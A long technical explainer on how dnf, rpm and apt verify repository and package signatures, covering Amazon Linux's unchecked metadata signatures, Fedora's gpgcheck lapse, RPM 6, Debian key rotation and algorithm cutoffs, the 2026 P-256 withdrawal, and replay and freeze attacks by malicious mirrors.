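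Computers with a fixed mirror still check package signatures, but nothing else. Cappos and colleagues found yum in the same position in 2008, vulnerable to old packages and false dependencies. Spacek hoped that signed metadata would stop a mirror from keeping older packages in place. It would only partly do this, because without an expiry date the mirror could still serve a complete old repository.

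Using both methods together would be stronger than using either alone. The metalink is better at showing that metadata is current, while a signature would still work for users who no longer use the metalink. Fedora's people are less concerned about those users. In the March 2025 thread, someone who evidently works on Fedora's infrastructure replied that signing may happen at some point but "doesn't really add any security for us". No firm plan to sign metadata seems to have followed in 2026, and the signature change in Fedora 45 concerns packages, not metadata.

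Users who try to turn on the check for Fedora's repositories either get an error or change nothing. Phil V (2019) set `repo_gpgcheck=1` in Fedora's repo files, and dnf then failed because the signature file didn't exist (*GPG signature repomd.xml.asc is not available in fedora repositories*). In response, the developers made the error message clearer. In the 2025 thread, another user put the setting in dnf's general configuration file and reported that updates still worked. They worked because the `repo_gpgcheck=0` in Fedora's repo file overrides the general setting. According to *RFE: Add "type=rpm-md" and "repo_gpgcheck=0" to Fedora repo files*, that line was meant to let zypper, which expects signed metadata, load Fedora's repositories.

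### Signing a third-party rpm repository

The publisher of a third-party repository can sign both layers. With the packages in `/srv/repo`, these commands are enough:

```
rpmsign --addsign /srv/repo/*.rpm
createrepo_c /srv/repo
gpg --armor --detach-sign /srv/repo/repodata/repomd.xml
```

The first command writes a signature into each package, using the key named in the publisher's rpm configuration. The second creates the repodata directory, and the third creates repomd.xml.asc. Packages must be signed before `createrepo_c` runs, because signing changes the package file and its hash would no longer match the one in primary.xml. The last two commands have to run again whenever a package changes.

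Users then need a repo file such as this one:

```
[example]
name=Example repository
baseurl=https://repo.example.org/fedora
gpgcheck=1
repo_gpgcheck=1
gpgkey=https://repo.example.org/key.asc
```

To check the signatures by hand, a user can download key.asc, repomd.xml, repomd.xml.asc and a package, and run:

```
gpg --dearmor < key.asc > key.gpg
gpg --no-default-keyring --keyring ./key.gpg \
    --verify repomd.xml.asc repomd.xml

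sudo rpmkeys --import key.asc
rpmkeys --checksig hello-2.12-1.x86_64.rpm
```

LibreWolf, a web browser project, publishes its repository with these settings. In March 2025 its users began seeing the error "Signing key not found" when they updated, although the key was on their computers and the signature was good when they checked it by hand. A new version of DNF5 had stopped fetching missing keys for metadata checks. The developers fixed this within weeks, but one forum reply had suggested turning off repo_gpgcheck in the meantime.

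Fyra Labs, which runs a third-party repository called Terra, then reported the same kind of failure again in *DNF Regression Preventing Terra from Loading (Round 2)*. In April 2026, Fedora users traced a different fault to the `repo_gpgcheck` setting. According to *dnf5daemon-server hangs for 5 minutes per repository with repo_gpgcheck=1, breaking gnome-software*, a background service stalled for each repository with signed metadata, which also delayed shutdowns. Since Fedora's own repositories don't use this check, its developers can break it without noticing on their own machines. Apt's equivalent runs on every Debian computer at every update, so a similar bug would be hard to miss.

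### Signed but unchecked: Amazon Linux

Amazon Linux, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides mainly for its cloud servers, now publishes metadata signatures but doesn't check them by default. According to AWS's *Repository metadata signing in AL2023*, repositories have included the signature file `repomd.xml.asc` since release 2023.11.20260406, because a compromised mirror or connection could otherwise alter the metadata to hide or block security updates. The repo files still contain `repo_gpgcheck=0`. AWS recommends changing this to 1, but only after administrators have prepared their automated systems.

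The preparation is necessary because dnf keeps a separate set of keys for each repository's metadata checks. The first time it verifies a repository's metadata, it prompts the user to import the signing key, even though the same key is already on the disk and dnf already uses it for packages. The default answer is No. When a nightly script runs the update, nobody is there to type "y", so dnf doesn't import the key and the check fails.

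When a signature check fails, dnf's response depends on a setting called skip_if_unavailable. With this on, dnf skips any repository it can't use and carries on with the others. This is sensible when an optional server is down, but dnf treats a failed signature check the same way. Amazon's repo files turn the setting on, so the command installs nothing from the affected repository and still exits with status 0, the code for success. AWS's *Repository metadata signing in AL2027*, which covers the preview of the next version of Amazon Linux, includes sample output for this case. One line reports that dnf could not find the signing key, but later lines report that the repositories are loaded and that there is "Nothing to do."

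A server in this state receives no security updates, while its monitoring shows every update as successful. Dnf doesn't install anything unverified, so forged packages stay out, but the server misses updates as it would in a freeze attack. Apt also continues after a failed check, using its old lists and giving a warning. Fedora's own repo file turns skip_if_unavailable off, so dnf stops with an error if it can't use the main repository. But Fedora's general default is on, and it applies to third-party repositories that don't set their own value, which is why the LibreWolf users saw "Nothing to do".

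AWS tells administrators to permanently add the option `-y`, which answers yes to every question, to all unattended dnf commands that download metadata. Dnf imports the key once per repository address. On Amazon Linux 2023 that address includes the system's version and the AWS region, so dnf asks again whether to import the key after an upgrade or a move to another region. It also always asks in new container images, which start without any imported keys. AWS also suggests searching dnf's output for the error text, since the exit code doesn't reveal the problem. A computer held at a release from before April 2026 can't use the check, because those releases have no signature file.

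For Amazon's own repositories, answering yes automatically adds little risk, because the key file arrived with the operating system. It is riskier when `gpgkey` is a web address, as in the LibreWolf example, because the computer then accepts whatever key the server sends the first time they connect.

AWS doesn't say why it left repo_gpgcheck off, but its warnings suggest the reason. If AWS had turned the check on for everyone, unattended servers that run updates without `-y` would have stopped receiving them while still reporting success. That would probably have done more harm than the attacks that the signature prevents. The preview of Amazon Linux 2027 has had signatures from the beginning and still leaves the check off.

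### How Fedora 41 lost its gpgcheck default

Fedora, RHEL and Amazon Linux all rely on package signatures, so a lapse in gpgcheck is serious. One occurred in 2024, when Fedora 41 upgraded dnf to DNF5. Fedora 40's general configuration file had set `gpgcheck=True` for any repository that didn't specify a value. The new file for DNF5 omitted that setting.

On November 29, 2024, a user reported the difference in a bug titled *DNF has no default enabled gpgcheck setting*, after adding a repository whose repo file didn't set gpgcheck. Fedora 40 would have prompted the user to import the repository's key. Fedora 41 installed the package and printed "Warning: skipped PGP checks for 1 package from repository". Fedora's own repositories were unaffected because their repo files explicitly enable gpgcheck.

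Petr Pisar, investigating for Fedora, found that both generations of dnf left the package signature check off unless a configuration file turned it on. DNF5's developers preferred to leave the built-in default alone and let Fedora change its configuration. The update, *fedora-release-41-29* (sgallagh, 2024), reached users on December 5, six days after the report. Testers confirmed that dnf now checked packages from a repository whose file had no gpgcheck line. Fedora deserves credit for the quick repair, but the episode shows the risk of keeping a secure default only in a file that someone has to remember to copy.

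By default, DNF5 doesn't check the signature of a package file that the user gives it directly rather than installing from a repository. The localpkg_gpgcheck setting turns this check on.

### The report about offline upgrades

In an offline upgrade, Fedora downloads updates while the computer is in use and installs them during a restart, when no other programs are running. In August 2026 a user wrote in *Dnf offline upgrade skips GPG checks* that dnf warned of skipped signature checks during the restart. The user then had dnf sort packages into two directories, according to whether their repository had signature checks. After an offline upgrade of systemd, a core part of the operating system, all nine of its packages were in the directory for repositories without checks. Another user posted a log with the line "Warning: skipped OpenPGP checks for 7 packages from repository: updates".

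dnf does skip the check during the restart, as one of its developers had confirmed more than a year earlier. In April 2025, *Warning: skipped OpenPGP checks* (fuzzy9000, 2025) reported the same message for 700 packages after an upgrade from Fedora 41 to 42. The developer replied that dnf verifies the signatures earlier, during a trial run of the installation right after the download. During the restart, it reads the stored packages through temporary repositories that don't have the check turned on.

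The warning is accurate about the restart, but it doesn't mean the packages were never checked. Neither discussion contains a case of a forged package getting through. To exploit the gap, an attacker would have to replace files on disk between the download and the restart. That normally takes superuser rights, as it does with apt's stored lists.

Pisar asked in the 2025 discussion whether the omission was a bug or a feature. It might have been deliberate, since some Raspberry Pi computers have no battery-powered clock and had therefore rejected valid keys during upgrades. No one had answered by the end of May 2025, and dnf still behaved the same way in the August 2026 log. The warning at least needs rewording, since it appears even when the earlier check has succeeded.

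### What RPM 6 changes in package signatures

Yum and dnf pass packages to a lower-level program, rpm, which unpacks and installs them, as dpkg does for apt. For most of its history, rpm was less strict than dnf. According to Fedora Project's *Enforcing signature checking by default*, it verified a signature if the package had one and the key was available, but never required one. Someone who ran rpm directly could therefore install an unsigned package.

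Matilainen (2025) announced in *RPM 6.0.0 released!* that RPM 6 requires a valid signature by default. A package can also have several signatures, whereas earlier versions allowed only one of each kind. This should make it easier to change keys or algorithms, because a publisher can sign with both the old key and the new one. RPM 6 also supports post-quantum keys, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and identifies keys by their full fingerprints instead of short IDs that two keys might share. According to RPM's draft release notes, `rpmsign --addsign` adds a signature and `rpmsign --resign` replaces all existing ones.

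Fedora was slow to adopt the stricter default, although the change is only one line of configuration. It raises the required verification level from "digest" (hashes only) to "all" (hashes and signatures). Fedora Project's *RPM 6.0* records that Fedora 43 adopted the new rpm without this change because its developers ran out of time. They then moved the change from Fedora 44 to 45. Comments on Fedora Project's *F45 Change Proposal* attribute the difficulty to automated systems that install freshly built packages for testing before anyone has signed them. One contributor reported that the new rule had affected almost all jobs in one such system.

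Fedora's development branch adopted the rule on February 16, 2026 (King, 2025, *Changes/Enforcing signature checking by default*). *Announcing Fedora Linux 45 Beta* (Moloney, 2026) listed it among the main changes, and Fedora 45 came out on November 3. RHEL will probably follow. During the vote on the proposal, a committee member noted that Fedora 46 will become the basis of CentOS Stream 11, the distribution from which Red Hat develops RHEL (alking, *Change: Enforcing_signature_checking_by_default*).

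Most people will notice no difference, because dnf already required signatures from the repositories they use. The new rule mainly affects people who build their own packages. They can run a short setup script so that rpm signs their packages automatically, or skip the check for one command with `--nosignature`. A repository with `gpgcheck=0` remains exempt, because dnf turns off rpm's signature check for its packages. The temporary repositories in an offline upgrade may be exempt for the same reason. If so, the stricter rpm would not restore the check that dnf skips during the restart.

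## Distributing archive keys and retiring keys and algorithms

Apt and dnf can check a signature only if the right public key is already on the computer. The distribution has to get the key there, replace it every few years, and make computers reject it when it is no longer safe.

### The first key and the keyring package

A new Debian system gets its keys from the installation image. According to the APT manual, a default installation contains every key needed for the default repositories, so most users never handle one. But the image has to be genuine, because an attacker who altered it could replace the keys or turn off the checks. Debian publishes the hashes of its images in a signed file, but someone installing Debian for the first time has no trusted copy of the key needed to verify the signature, and in practice relies on the HTTPS connection to Debian's website.

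OpenPGP lets people sign one another's keys, so a stricter method is to look for a chain of signatures that leads from someone the user knows personally to the archive key. The Debian Wiki suggests starting one at a Debian conference or a local Linux group, but few people will do this to install an operating system.

After installation, Debian distributes new keys through ordinary updates to the debian-archive-keyring package, which contains its public keys. A new version can add or remove keys. Apt uses the keys it already has to verify the repository that delivers the new ones, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

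This fails if a computer misses the changeover. A machine that has been switched off for years may have only expired keys, and then it can't verify the repository that contains their replacements. Someone has to fetch the new keyring by hand. The wiki gives an example from the Hurd version of Debian, an unofficial port. Apt reported an unknown key, but the installed keyring package was already the newest version, and an attempt to get the key from a public keyserver timed out.

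RPM-based distributions deliver keys in much the same way. According to AWS, the packages that configure each repository on Amazon Linux also install that repository's public keys.

### The key change for Debian 4.0

Debian's first key changes went badly. At the time it used a new key each year, and in January 2006 it began signing the Release file with both the 2005 and 2006 keys so that a computer with either one could verify the file. Because of a bug, apt required both keys. Debian had also put the new key on its website with no announcement and no real way to verify it. It fixed the bug in apt 0.6.43.1 and created the keyring package to distribute its keys.

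The next change gave Debian 4.0 a key for its whole lifetime:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2006 | Debian starts signing with the new key as well as the 2006 key |
| February 7, 2007 | The 2006 key expires |
| April 2007 | Debian releases version 4.0 |
| July 1, 2009 | The new key expires |

The overlap lasted only a few months, and Debian began using the new key before announcing it or adding it to the keyring package. Users saw a puzzling warning about a missing key, but updates still worked because the 2006 signature was valid. When the 2006 key expired, a test version of the Debian 4.0 installer stopped working because its images contained no other key. Nobody can update the keys on an existing disc, so an archive key has to last about as long as the images that depend on it.

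Debian now allows much more time. The release key for Debian 11 is valid from February 13, 2021, six months before that version came out, to February 11, 2029. Debian created the equivalent key for Debian 12 in January 2023, so the two overlap for about six years.

Smaller publishers can plan key changes the same way. The SecureDrop project, which makes a system newsrooms use to receive documents from anonymous sources, announced in September 2026 that it would start signing releases with a new key in early 2027. The current key dates from 2021. Existing installations will switch automatically, and the months of notice give other users time to verify the new key.

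### Third-party repositories and Signed-By

Users adding a third-party repository to apt usually used to run `apt-key add`, which put the repository's key in a shared keyring. Apt accepted any key in that keyring for any repository. If a user added the key of a small music player project, whoever held that key could sign a forged Debian Release file that the user's apt would accept. They would still have needed a way to deliver it, such as running a mirror.

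The Signed-By setting ties a key to one source. An entry for a third-party repository looks like this:

```
Types: deb
URIs: https://repo.example.org/debian
Suites: stable
Components: main
Signed-By: /usr/share/keyrings/example.gpg
```

Apt accepts only the keys in example.gpg for this repository. If the entry for Debian's own repository also has a Signed-By line, the example key can't be used to forge Debian's files.

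Debian 13 removed the apt-key command, but users can still add a key that works for every source without a Signed-By line. They do this by copying the key into `/etc/apt/trusted.gpg.d`, a method the Debian Wiki still describes. The command `apt --audit update` lists the sources that lack a Signed-By line, as Prokop (2026) shows in *apt, SHA-1 keys + 2026-02-01*.

Signed-By limits what the key can do, but a third-party repository can still offer a "newer" version of a core Debian package, and the scripts in its packages run with superuser rights. The setting therefore protects Debian's files from someone who steals the music player's key, but it doesn't protect the user from the music player's developers.

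The key can be in a separate file or in the source entry. The APT manual recommends the second option for most users. It also advises publishers to ship a keyring package, so that later keys reach users automatically. These two recommendations are hard to combine, because a package can easily replace its own key file but not text that a user has pasted into a configuration file. The separate file seems better for a repository that will last for years.

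Apt's developers have also removed some less common uses of Signed-By. Since 2024, users can no longer require a specific subkey (a secondary key belonging to a main key). Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.5 Released with Up to 20% Faster Dependency Resolution* (2026) reports two further changes from October 2026. Apt now discourages naming a key by its fingerprint instead of giving a file, and it ignores Signed-By fields inside Release files, which publishers could use to list the keys to accept for the next update.

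### Fetching a key from a website

Many third-party publishers tell users to download the key with a command like this one, adapted from the Debian Wiki:

```
curl https://repo.example.org/key.asc |
  sudo gpg --dearmor -o /usr/share/keyrings/example.gpg
```

The command converts the key to another format and saves it, without checking whose key it is. The user therefore trusts the page that gave the command, the certificate authority that confirmed the website's identity, and everyone who could change files on the web server at that moment. If the same server provides the packages, an intruder can supply a false key and matching malicious packages, and apt will accept both.

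The signature becomes useful after the first download. Apt rejects later files signed with a different key, so someone who breaks into the web server a month later can't attack existing users unless the publisher keeps the private key there too.

A user can compare the key's fingerprint with one from another source, such as a printed manual or a developer's own page. The wiki warns against using the short, eight-digit form, because an attacker can create another key with the same digits. It also says there is no standard place to look for a repository's key. Debian's extrepo tool provides the addresses and keys of some popular repositories, so users don't have to search for them. The list is maintained by Debian, which users have to trust anyway.

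### Where the private keys are kept

Debian has two kinds of archive key. The automatic signing key has to be available to the archive's servers because they publish new metadata unattended. An intruder on those servers could sign files with the key and might be able to copy it. The release key stays offline, where an intruder on the servers can't reach it. People use it by hand to sign new stable releases and their point releases, which would be impractical for daily updates.

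Amazon signs repomd.xml with a key in AWS KMS, its cloud service for managing keys. The publishing system requests signatures from the service and never handles the private key, so signing stays automatic and the key is very hard to copy. However, an intruder who gains permission to use the service can still get malicious metadata signed, and the intruder at Red Hat in 2008 needed only a few genuine signatures.

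If a publisher loses a key, the existing signatures remain valid but the publisher can't sign anything new with it. The publisher can switch to a second key if users' computers already have it. A third-party publisher with only one key has to ask every user to install a new one by hand, and to users that request looks just like an attack.

Theft is worse because the thief can sign a false top-level file and needs only a mirror or a position on the network to deliver it. Apt doesn't check online whether a key has been revoked, so a computer keeps accepting the stolen key until it receives a new keyring package. An attacker who controls the computer's connection can block that package.

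Debian's offline key helps with recovery but doesn't prevent this attack. Apt accepts a file if any one of the accepted keys has signed it, which also makes overlapping keys possible. A thief with the automatic key can therefore leave out the offline signature. But after Debian withdraws the stolen key, it can use the offline key to sign an update that computers will accept.

In Amazon Linux's repository for NVIDIA's software, NVIDIA's key signs the packages and an Amazon key signs the metadata. If an administrator turns on both signature checks, an attacker would need both keys to get a forged package accepted. Amazon leaves the metadata check off by default, so most users don't get this protection.

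### From GnuPG to sqv

Even if nobody has stolen a key, a distribution sometimes has to withdraw it because its algorithm has become weak. Debian recently replaced the program that both checks signatures for apt and enforces the rules on which algorithms are allowed.

Apt had used GnuPG's gpgv ever since it began checking signatures. Three former GnuPG developers started Sequoia in 2017 and wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. *Moving apt (and hence bootstraps) from GnuPG to Sequioa (via gpgv-sq)*, by the apt developer Klode (2024), describes how apt came to use Sequoia. The first plan was to use gpgv-sq, Sequoia's substitute for gpgv. Klode then chose sqv, a smaller program of about 2 MB that saved some 6 MB and showed clearly why a key was rejected. Sqv became the default in Debian's unstable branch in December 2024, on all the processor types Debian officially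 supports.

Ubuntu is moving more slowly. Ubuntu 26.10 installs Sequoia alongside GnuPG, but the `gpg` and `gpgv` commands still run GnuPG, according to *Ubuntu 26.10 Will Have a Rust-based GnuPG Replacement* (Rudra, 2026). Sequoia follows the current OpenPGP standard, RFC 9580, while GnuPG has chosen a rival specification called LibrePGP. A distribution that wants to use a new type of key may therefore find that only one of the two programs can read it.

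### Dated cut-offs

With sqv, apt reads a list of algorithms and the dates on which it will stop accepting them. Klode, under the user name jak (2025), in *release-notes*, asked Debian to document the dates for Debian 13. The table adds the older date for DSA from the policy file itself, Debian's *default-sequoia.config*:

| Date | What apt stops accepting |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2024 | DSA keys |
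| February 1, 2026 | Keys whose self-signatures use SHA-1; signatures that use SHA-224; version 3 signatures |
| February 1, 2028 | Keys on the Brainpool elliptic curves |
| February 1, 2030 | RSA keys shorter than 3,072 bits |

Apt starts warning users a year before each cutoff date, then begins rejecting the algorithm on that date even if nobody has updated the computer. This gives publishers a firm deadline, but a stable system can change its behavior overnight. Klode considered adding a setting to freeze the policy at a chosen date, for people who want a Debian 13 system to keep working exactly as it did.

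Ubuntu 24.04 applies its rules through GnuPG, and its developers had to revise them. The original rules triggered a warning for any key that was not RSA of at least 2,048 bits, Ed25519 or Ed448. *More nuanced public key algorithm revocation* (Hasenack, 2025) summarizes an update that turned the warning into an error but also made the list of accepted keys much longer, adding 1,024-bit RSA and several elliptic curves, including P-256. According to the test plan in *Update Released*, a repository with a 1,024-bit RSA key should still work with a warning, and one with a P-256 key should produce no warning.

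### What the SHA-1 cut-off broke

The February 2026 deadline affected publishers who may have thought they no longer used SHA-1. An OpenPGP key comes with information such as its owner's name and expiry date, which the owner signs with the key itself. A publisher could sign every Release file using a modern hash function and still have an old key whose self-signature used SHA-1.

Since 2017, researchers have been able to create two files with the same SHA-1 hash. To forge an existing self-signature, an attacker would have to match a hash that someone else had already produced. That is much harder, so apt's policy could allow SHA-1 in self-signatures for longer than elsewhere.

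In January 2025, well before the deadline, Debian's *gpgv-sq* (2025) recorded that a user of a development version of apt could not update Slack, the workplace chat program, because sqv rejected the SHA-1 self-signature on the repository's key. Debian had already relaxed its policy for such keys, but apparently not enough for sqv to accept this one.

Prokop tested the deadline a day early by setting a computer's clock to August 2026. A third-party repository that had caused only a warning then caused an error, and apt kept its old package lists. `apt update` also exited with code 100, so a script could detect the failure, whereas with the dnf settings on Amazon Linux, the equivalent failure looks like a success.

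The holder of the private key can make the repair with one Sequoia command, which renews the self-signature without changing the key's fingerprint. Users can't do this themselves. In the Debian discussion of the release notes, they were advised to contact the repository's provider.

If the provider doesn't respond, a user can copy apt's policy file and set a later cutoff date for SHA-1 in the copy. Prokop calls this a workaround, not a proper solution. Its main drawback is that the new date applies to every repository on the computer, so accepting one neglected key weakens the rules for all of them.

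### The withdrawal of P-256 in December 2026

P-256 is a NIST-standardized elliptic curve that many websites and signing tools use because its keys and signatures are short. Sigstore, which some publishers use to sign AI models, has also used it by default. In the first week of December 2026, Google and apt's developers both set dates for dropping it, although nobody had publicly shown that it was broken.

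On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, however, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the cryptography that protects sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

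On December 3, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that on March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys. Visitors to a site that still depends on one will see a full-page warning. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about a quarter of unexpired web certificates come from such authorities, but nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline. For now, a website may keep a P-256 key of its own.

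Linuxiac reported on December 4 that apt 3.3.9 already rejects P-256 keys when it uses GnuPG and will reject them from March 15 when it uses Sequoia. Apt's developers probably took that date from Google. The cut-off for GnuPG may be earlier for a technical reason, since the GnuPG settings list accepted algorithms without dates. Debian 13 and current Ubuntu releases don't normally receive new development versions of apt, so apt will continue to accept P-256 keys on those systems unless the distributions change the policy separately.

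On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the US warning referred to their findings. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name an algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they originally planned.

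P-256 is therefore a strong suspect, but there is no public confirmation. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that it had been broken, but added that cryptographers also call a system "broken" when it is only weaker than intended. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, could not confirm this and noted that Google may simply be following guidance from the NSA, whose list of approved algorithms has excluded P-256 since 2015.

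Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, found a better clue in how the NSA and Chrome treat 2,048-bit RSA. NIST estimates that P-256 is about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA, and so stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. Yet the NSA still allows 2,048-bit RSA, but not P-256, where older systems need it, and Chrome still trusts certificate authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA. This would make sense if P-256 were now the weaker of the two, or if the NSA knew of no system that needs P-256 and can't use something stronger. Garrett, who is not a cryptographer, thinks P-256 is "probably bad" but can't tell how bad.

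For Fedora, the web certificates may matter more than the package keys. An attacker who could forge the signature of a P-256 certificate authority could impersonate Fedora's metalink server and hide updates, as in the attack that Marczykowski-Górecki described, but wouldn't have to deceive an authority first. Chrome's rule doesn't apply to dnf.

### The distributions' own keys and post-quantum signatures

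Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora don't depend on P-256 for their archive keys. Debian's automatic signing keys and its release key for Debian 11 use 4,096-bit RSA, as do Ubuntu's archive key from 2018 and Fedora's keys up to at least Fedora 43. The December change in apt should therefore affect only third-party repositories, and probably few of them.

Debian's one possible weak point is the offline release key for Debian 12. It uses Ed25519, which is based on a 256-bit elliptic curve other than P-256. In its advisory, the NSA tells administrators to look out for this family of signatures too, and Garrett suspects that it may share whatever weakness P-256 has. This is a guess, and the NSA may have listed these signatures only because it never approved them. But if Garrett is right, the accompanying RSA signature would not help, because apt accepts a file with one valid signature. Debian would have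 to remove the Ed25519 key from its keyring package.

Post-quantum signatures would not be difficult to add to an apt repository. ML-DSA, the main NIST standard for them, produces signatures of about 3.3 KB at its middle security level, which is small next to an InRelease file of 137 KB. The hashes below the signature can stay as they are. If SHA-256 ever needs replacing, apt can use SHA-3, which it has supported since October 2026, according to Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.4 Adds SHA3 Support, Strengthens Download Verification* (2026). Fedora would have more work because it signs each package, though RPM 6 already accepts post-quantum keys and several signatures per package. None of the three distributions seems to have announced a date for the change.

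A distribution could sign with an old key and a post-quantum key side by side for years, as Debian does when it changes keys. Older computers would use the first signature and newer ones the second. However, the second signature adds no protection while computers still accept the first alone, because an attacker who can forge the first will omit the second. The distribution must eventually make its users' computers reject the old key, and any computer that has not received the new key by then will stop getting updates.

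## Stopping a mirror from serving old metadata

A signature stays valid for as long as computers accept the key that made it, about eight years for a Debian release key. The distribution fixes thousands of flaws in that time, but every old top-level file still has a valid signature and lists packages with those flaws. An attacker can copy such files from neglected mirrors and serve them again without breaking any cryptography. No popular package manager had a defence against this in 2008, when Cappos and colleagues published their study. They proposed putting an expiry date in the signed metadata. Debian adopted this for most of its repositories, while Ubuntu had the software for it in 2026 but had not turned it on.

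### Five attacks that need no stolen key

In a replay attack, the mirror serves metadata or packages older than those the computer has already seen. *Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) gives the example of a computer that downloads a week-old package list one day and accepts a year-old list the next. Most package managers won't replace an installed package with an older version, so the attacker has to wait until the user installs something new. Someone who installs a web server for the first time would then get last year's version, with flaws the distribution fixed months ago.

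In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the same metadata, so the computer never learns of later updates. *Attacks on Package Managers*, a web page by University of Arizona researchers, uses Debian's OpenSSL package as its example. An earlier version of this encryption library had a security flaw. A mirror could keep serving the package list from before the fix, leaving its users on the flawed version while their computers reported no available updates. The attack works on software that is already installed, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to do anything.

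A mismatched-version attack combines package versions from different dates. Suppose a mail server had a serious flaw only in January and a database had one only in March. No genuine package list contains both flawed versions, but a mirror that can write its own list can offer them together.

A mirror can add false requirements, called extraneous dependencies, to an unsigned package list. For example, it can make every package depend on one with a known flaw. The University of Arizona page describes two variations. A mirror can block an update by making it depend on a package that doesn't exist, which looks like the packager's mistake. A malicious third-party repository can offer a package that depends on all of the distribution's core packages, so the repository's users needlessly download them from the distribution's servers.

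In an endless-data attack, the server never stops sending data. When the researchers gave yum an endless repomd.xml, it filled the disk, quit without an error message and left the huge file behind. Apt limited file sizes only because it stored them as fixed-length numbers, which allowed 4 GB per file on a 32-bit computer and about 18 million terabytes on a 64-bit one. On Fedora and Ubuntu, a full disk stopped logging and mail delivery, and corrupted databases.

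### How ten package managers compared

Cappos and colleagues grouped the package managers by what the distribution signs. The last column shows what a mirror could still do if developers implemented each scheme as well as possible. It leaves out endless data attacks, which affected all ten package managers and have little to do with signatures.

| What the distribution signs | Package managers | What a mirror could do in 2008 | What it could do at best |
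|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pacman, Slaktool, BSD ports | Serve any package it liked | The same |
| Each package | yum, urpmi | Add a vulnerable package to any installation | Mix old versions, replay, freeze |
| Each package's metadata | Portage, Stork | Mix old versions (Portage) or freeze one snapshot (Stork) | Freeze |
| The top-level file | apt, APT-RPM, YaST | Replay or freeze one snapshot | Nothing |

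The top-level signature comes first partly because it ties all the versions together and partly because it is easy to renew. An expiry date is useful only if the distribution signs again before each deadline, which takes one new signature for a top-level file. A distribution that signed only packages would have to re-sign every package each time, or 69,830 packages for Debian 13.

A top-level file doesn't help with a package that arrives by itself, and this drawback is hard to remove. A package manager could keep every list it receives, but that would help only with packages from repositories it already uses. A signature inside the package avoids the problem, although it doesn't show whether the package is out of date.

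Stork already signed package metadata. To try two layers, the researchers added a signed top-level file with an expiry date and had to send users a new key for it. Stork also supported a third layer, signatures inside packages, but none of the packages that users had uploaded had them. The researchers took this as evidence, though far from conclusive, that two layers are enough.

### Where the estimates come from

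The researchers estimated the number of compromised computers by combining their 13-day CentOS log with a year of CentOS history, which contained 58,165 versions of 3,020 packages. They took the 25 vulnerable versions from the outdated ones and counted the clients that would have received any of them.

| What the mirror can serve | Clients compromised in 13 days | Who counts as compromised |
|---|---|---|
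| Any package, or a false dependency | Roughly 3,500 | Anyone who installs anything |
| Any mixture of old versions | Around 900 | Anyone who requests a package with a vulnerable version |
| One old snapshot | Under 500 | Anyone who requests a package that was vulnerable on the attacker's chosen date |
| Only current metadata | 0 | Nobody |

CentOS uses yum, so only the first row describes the computers in the log as they were. The other rows apply other package managers' rules to the same requests. The figures of 900 and 500 are upper bounds because a replay attack works only on new installations, and the log does not show which requests those were.

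The zero follows from the researchers' assumption that metadata lists no version the attacker can exploit before it expires. With a seven-day expiry this isn't quite true, since a file signed on Monday still lists the flawed version of a package that the distribution fixes on Tuesday.

Other simplifications make the estimates too low. Several office computers behind one internet address appeared in the log as a single client. The rented server had a bandwidth limit and carried several distributions. A real attacker would also look for flaws in popular packages instead of picking 25 at random.

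The study's best-known result is that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 clients in that week. The range presumably runs from package managers that accept an old snapshot to those with little or no protection. It is rough, because the 13-day figure for the least protected group is equivalent to nearly 1,900 clients a week. It also doesn't account for any extra precautions a distribution takes.

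### Precautions that partly worked

Debian and Ubuntu already had separate servers for security updates. Apt installs the newest version that any of its sources offers, so it chooses a fixed version on the security server over an older one on a mirror. But if the security server was unreachable, apt used the mirror alone. Popular tools for finding a fast mirror, such as netselect-apt, also left the security server out of the settings they wrote, so people who used them probably stopped getting security updates from it.

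Many distributions automatically checked that their mirrors were up to date. Such checks find mirrors that have fallen behind by accident, but a malicious operator can work out which address the checks come from, send current files there and send old ones to everyone else.

Fedora let a mirror operator claim a range of internet addresses and directed users in that range to the operator's mirror. A university could use this to keep traffic on its own network, but an attacker could claim the addresses of a government agency. In February 2009 Samuel and Cappos wrote that Fedora apparently planned to keep the system anyway. Fedora's metalink now limits what such a mirror can do.

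CentOS sent each request to a different mirror. This made replay attacks harder because one operator rarely supplied both the lists and the packages. However, it also exposed each user to more operators who could send endless data.

### The Valid-Until field

The researchers published their web page on July 10, 2008. Ulen reported the problem to Ubuntu in *Package managers vulnerable to replay and endless data attacks*. Colin Watson, an Ubuntu developer, and the head of system administration agreed that Ubuntu would regenerate the Release files for security updates at least twice a day, and that apt would raise an alarm if one was more than a day old. Watson recognized that a breakdown of a day or so in Ubuntu's publishing system would then alarm millions of users. Ubuntu does not seem to have carried out the plan.

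Debian chose a longer period. In *Bug#499897*, Palfrader proposed an optional Valid-Until field in Release files and asked for apt to reject any file whose Valid-Until date had passed. In *Valid-Until*, Jaspert (2008) added the field to Debian's archive software on September 23, with a limit of seven days. The security archive got a limit of ten days and a weekly job to renew the file, since a week can pass without a security update. In *Valid-Until in release of jessie*, Donis Garcia (2017) quoted a Release file from Devuan, a Debian derivative, with a Date of June 18, 2017 and a Valid-Until date exactly a week later.

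Kinkhorst (2008) noted in *Bug#499897* that Debian had already signed many Release files without the field, so an attacker could serve one of those unless apt rejected every file that lacked it.

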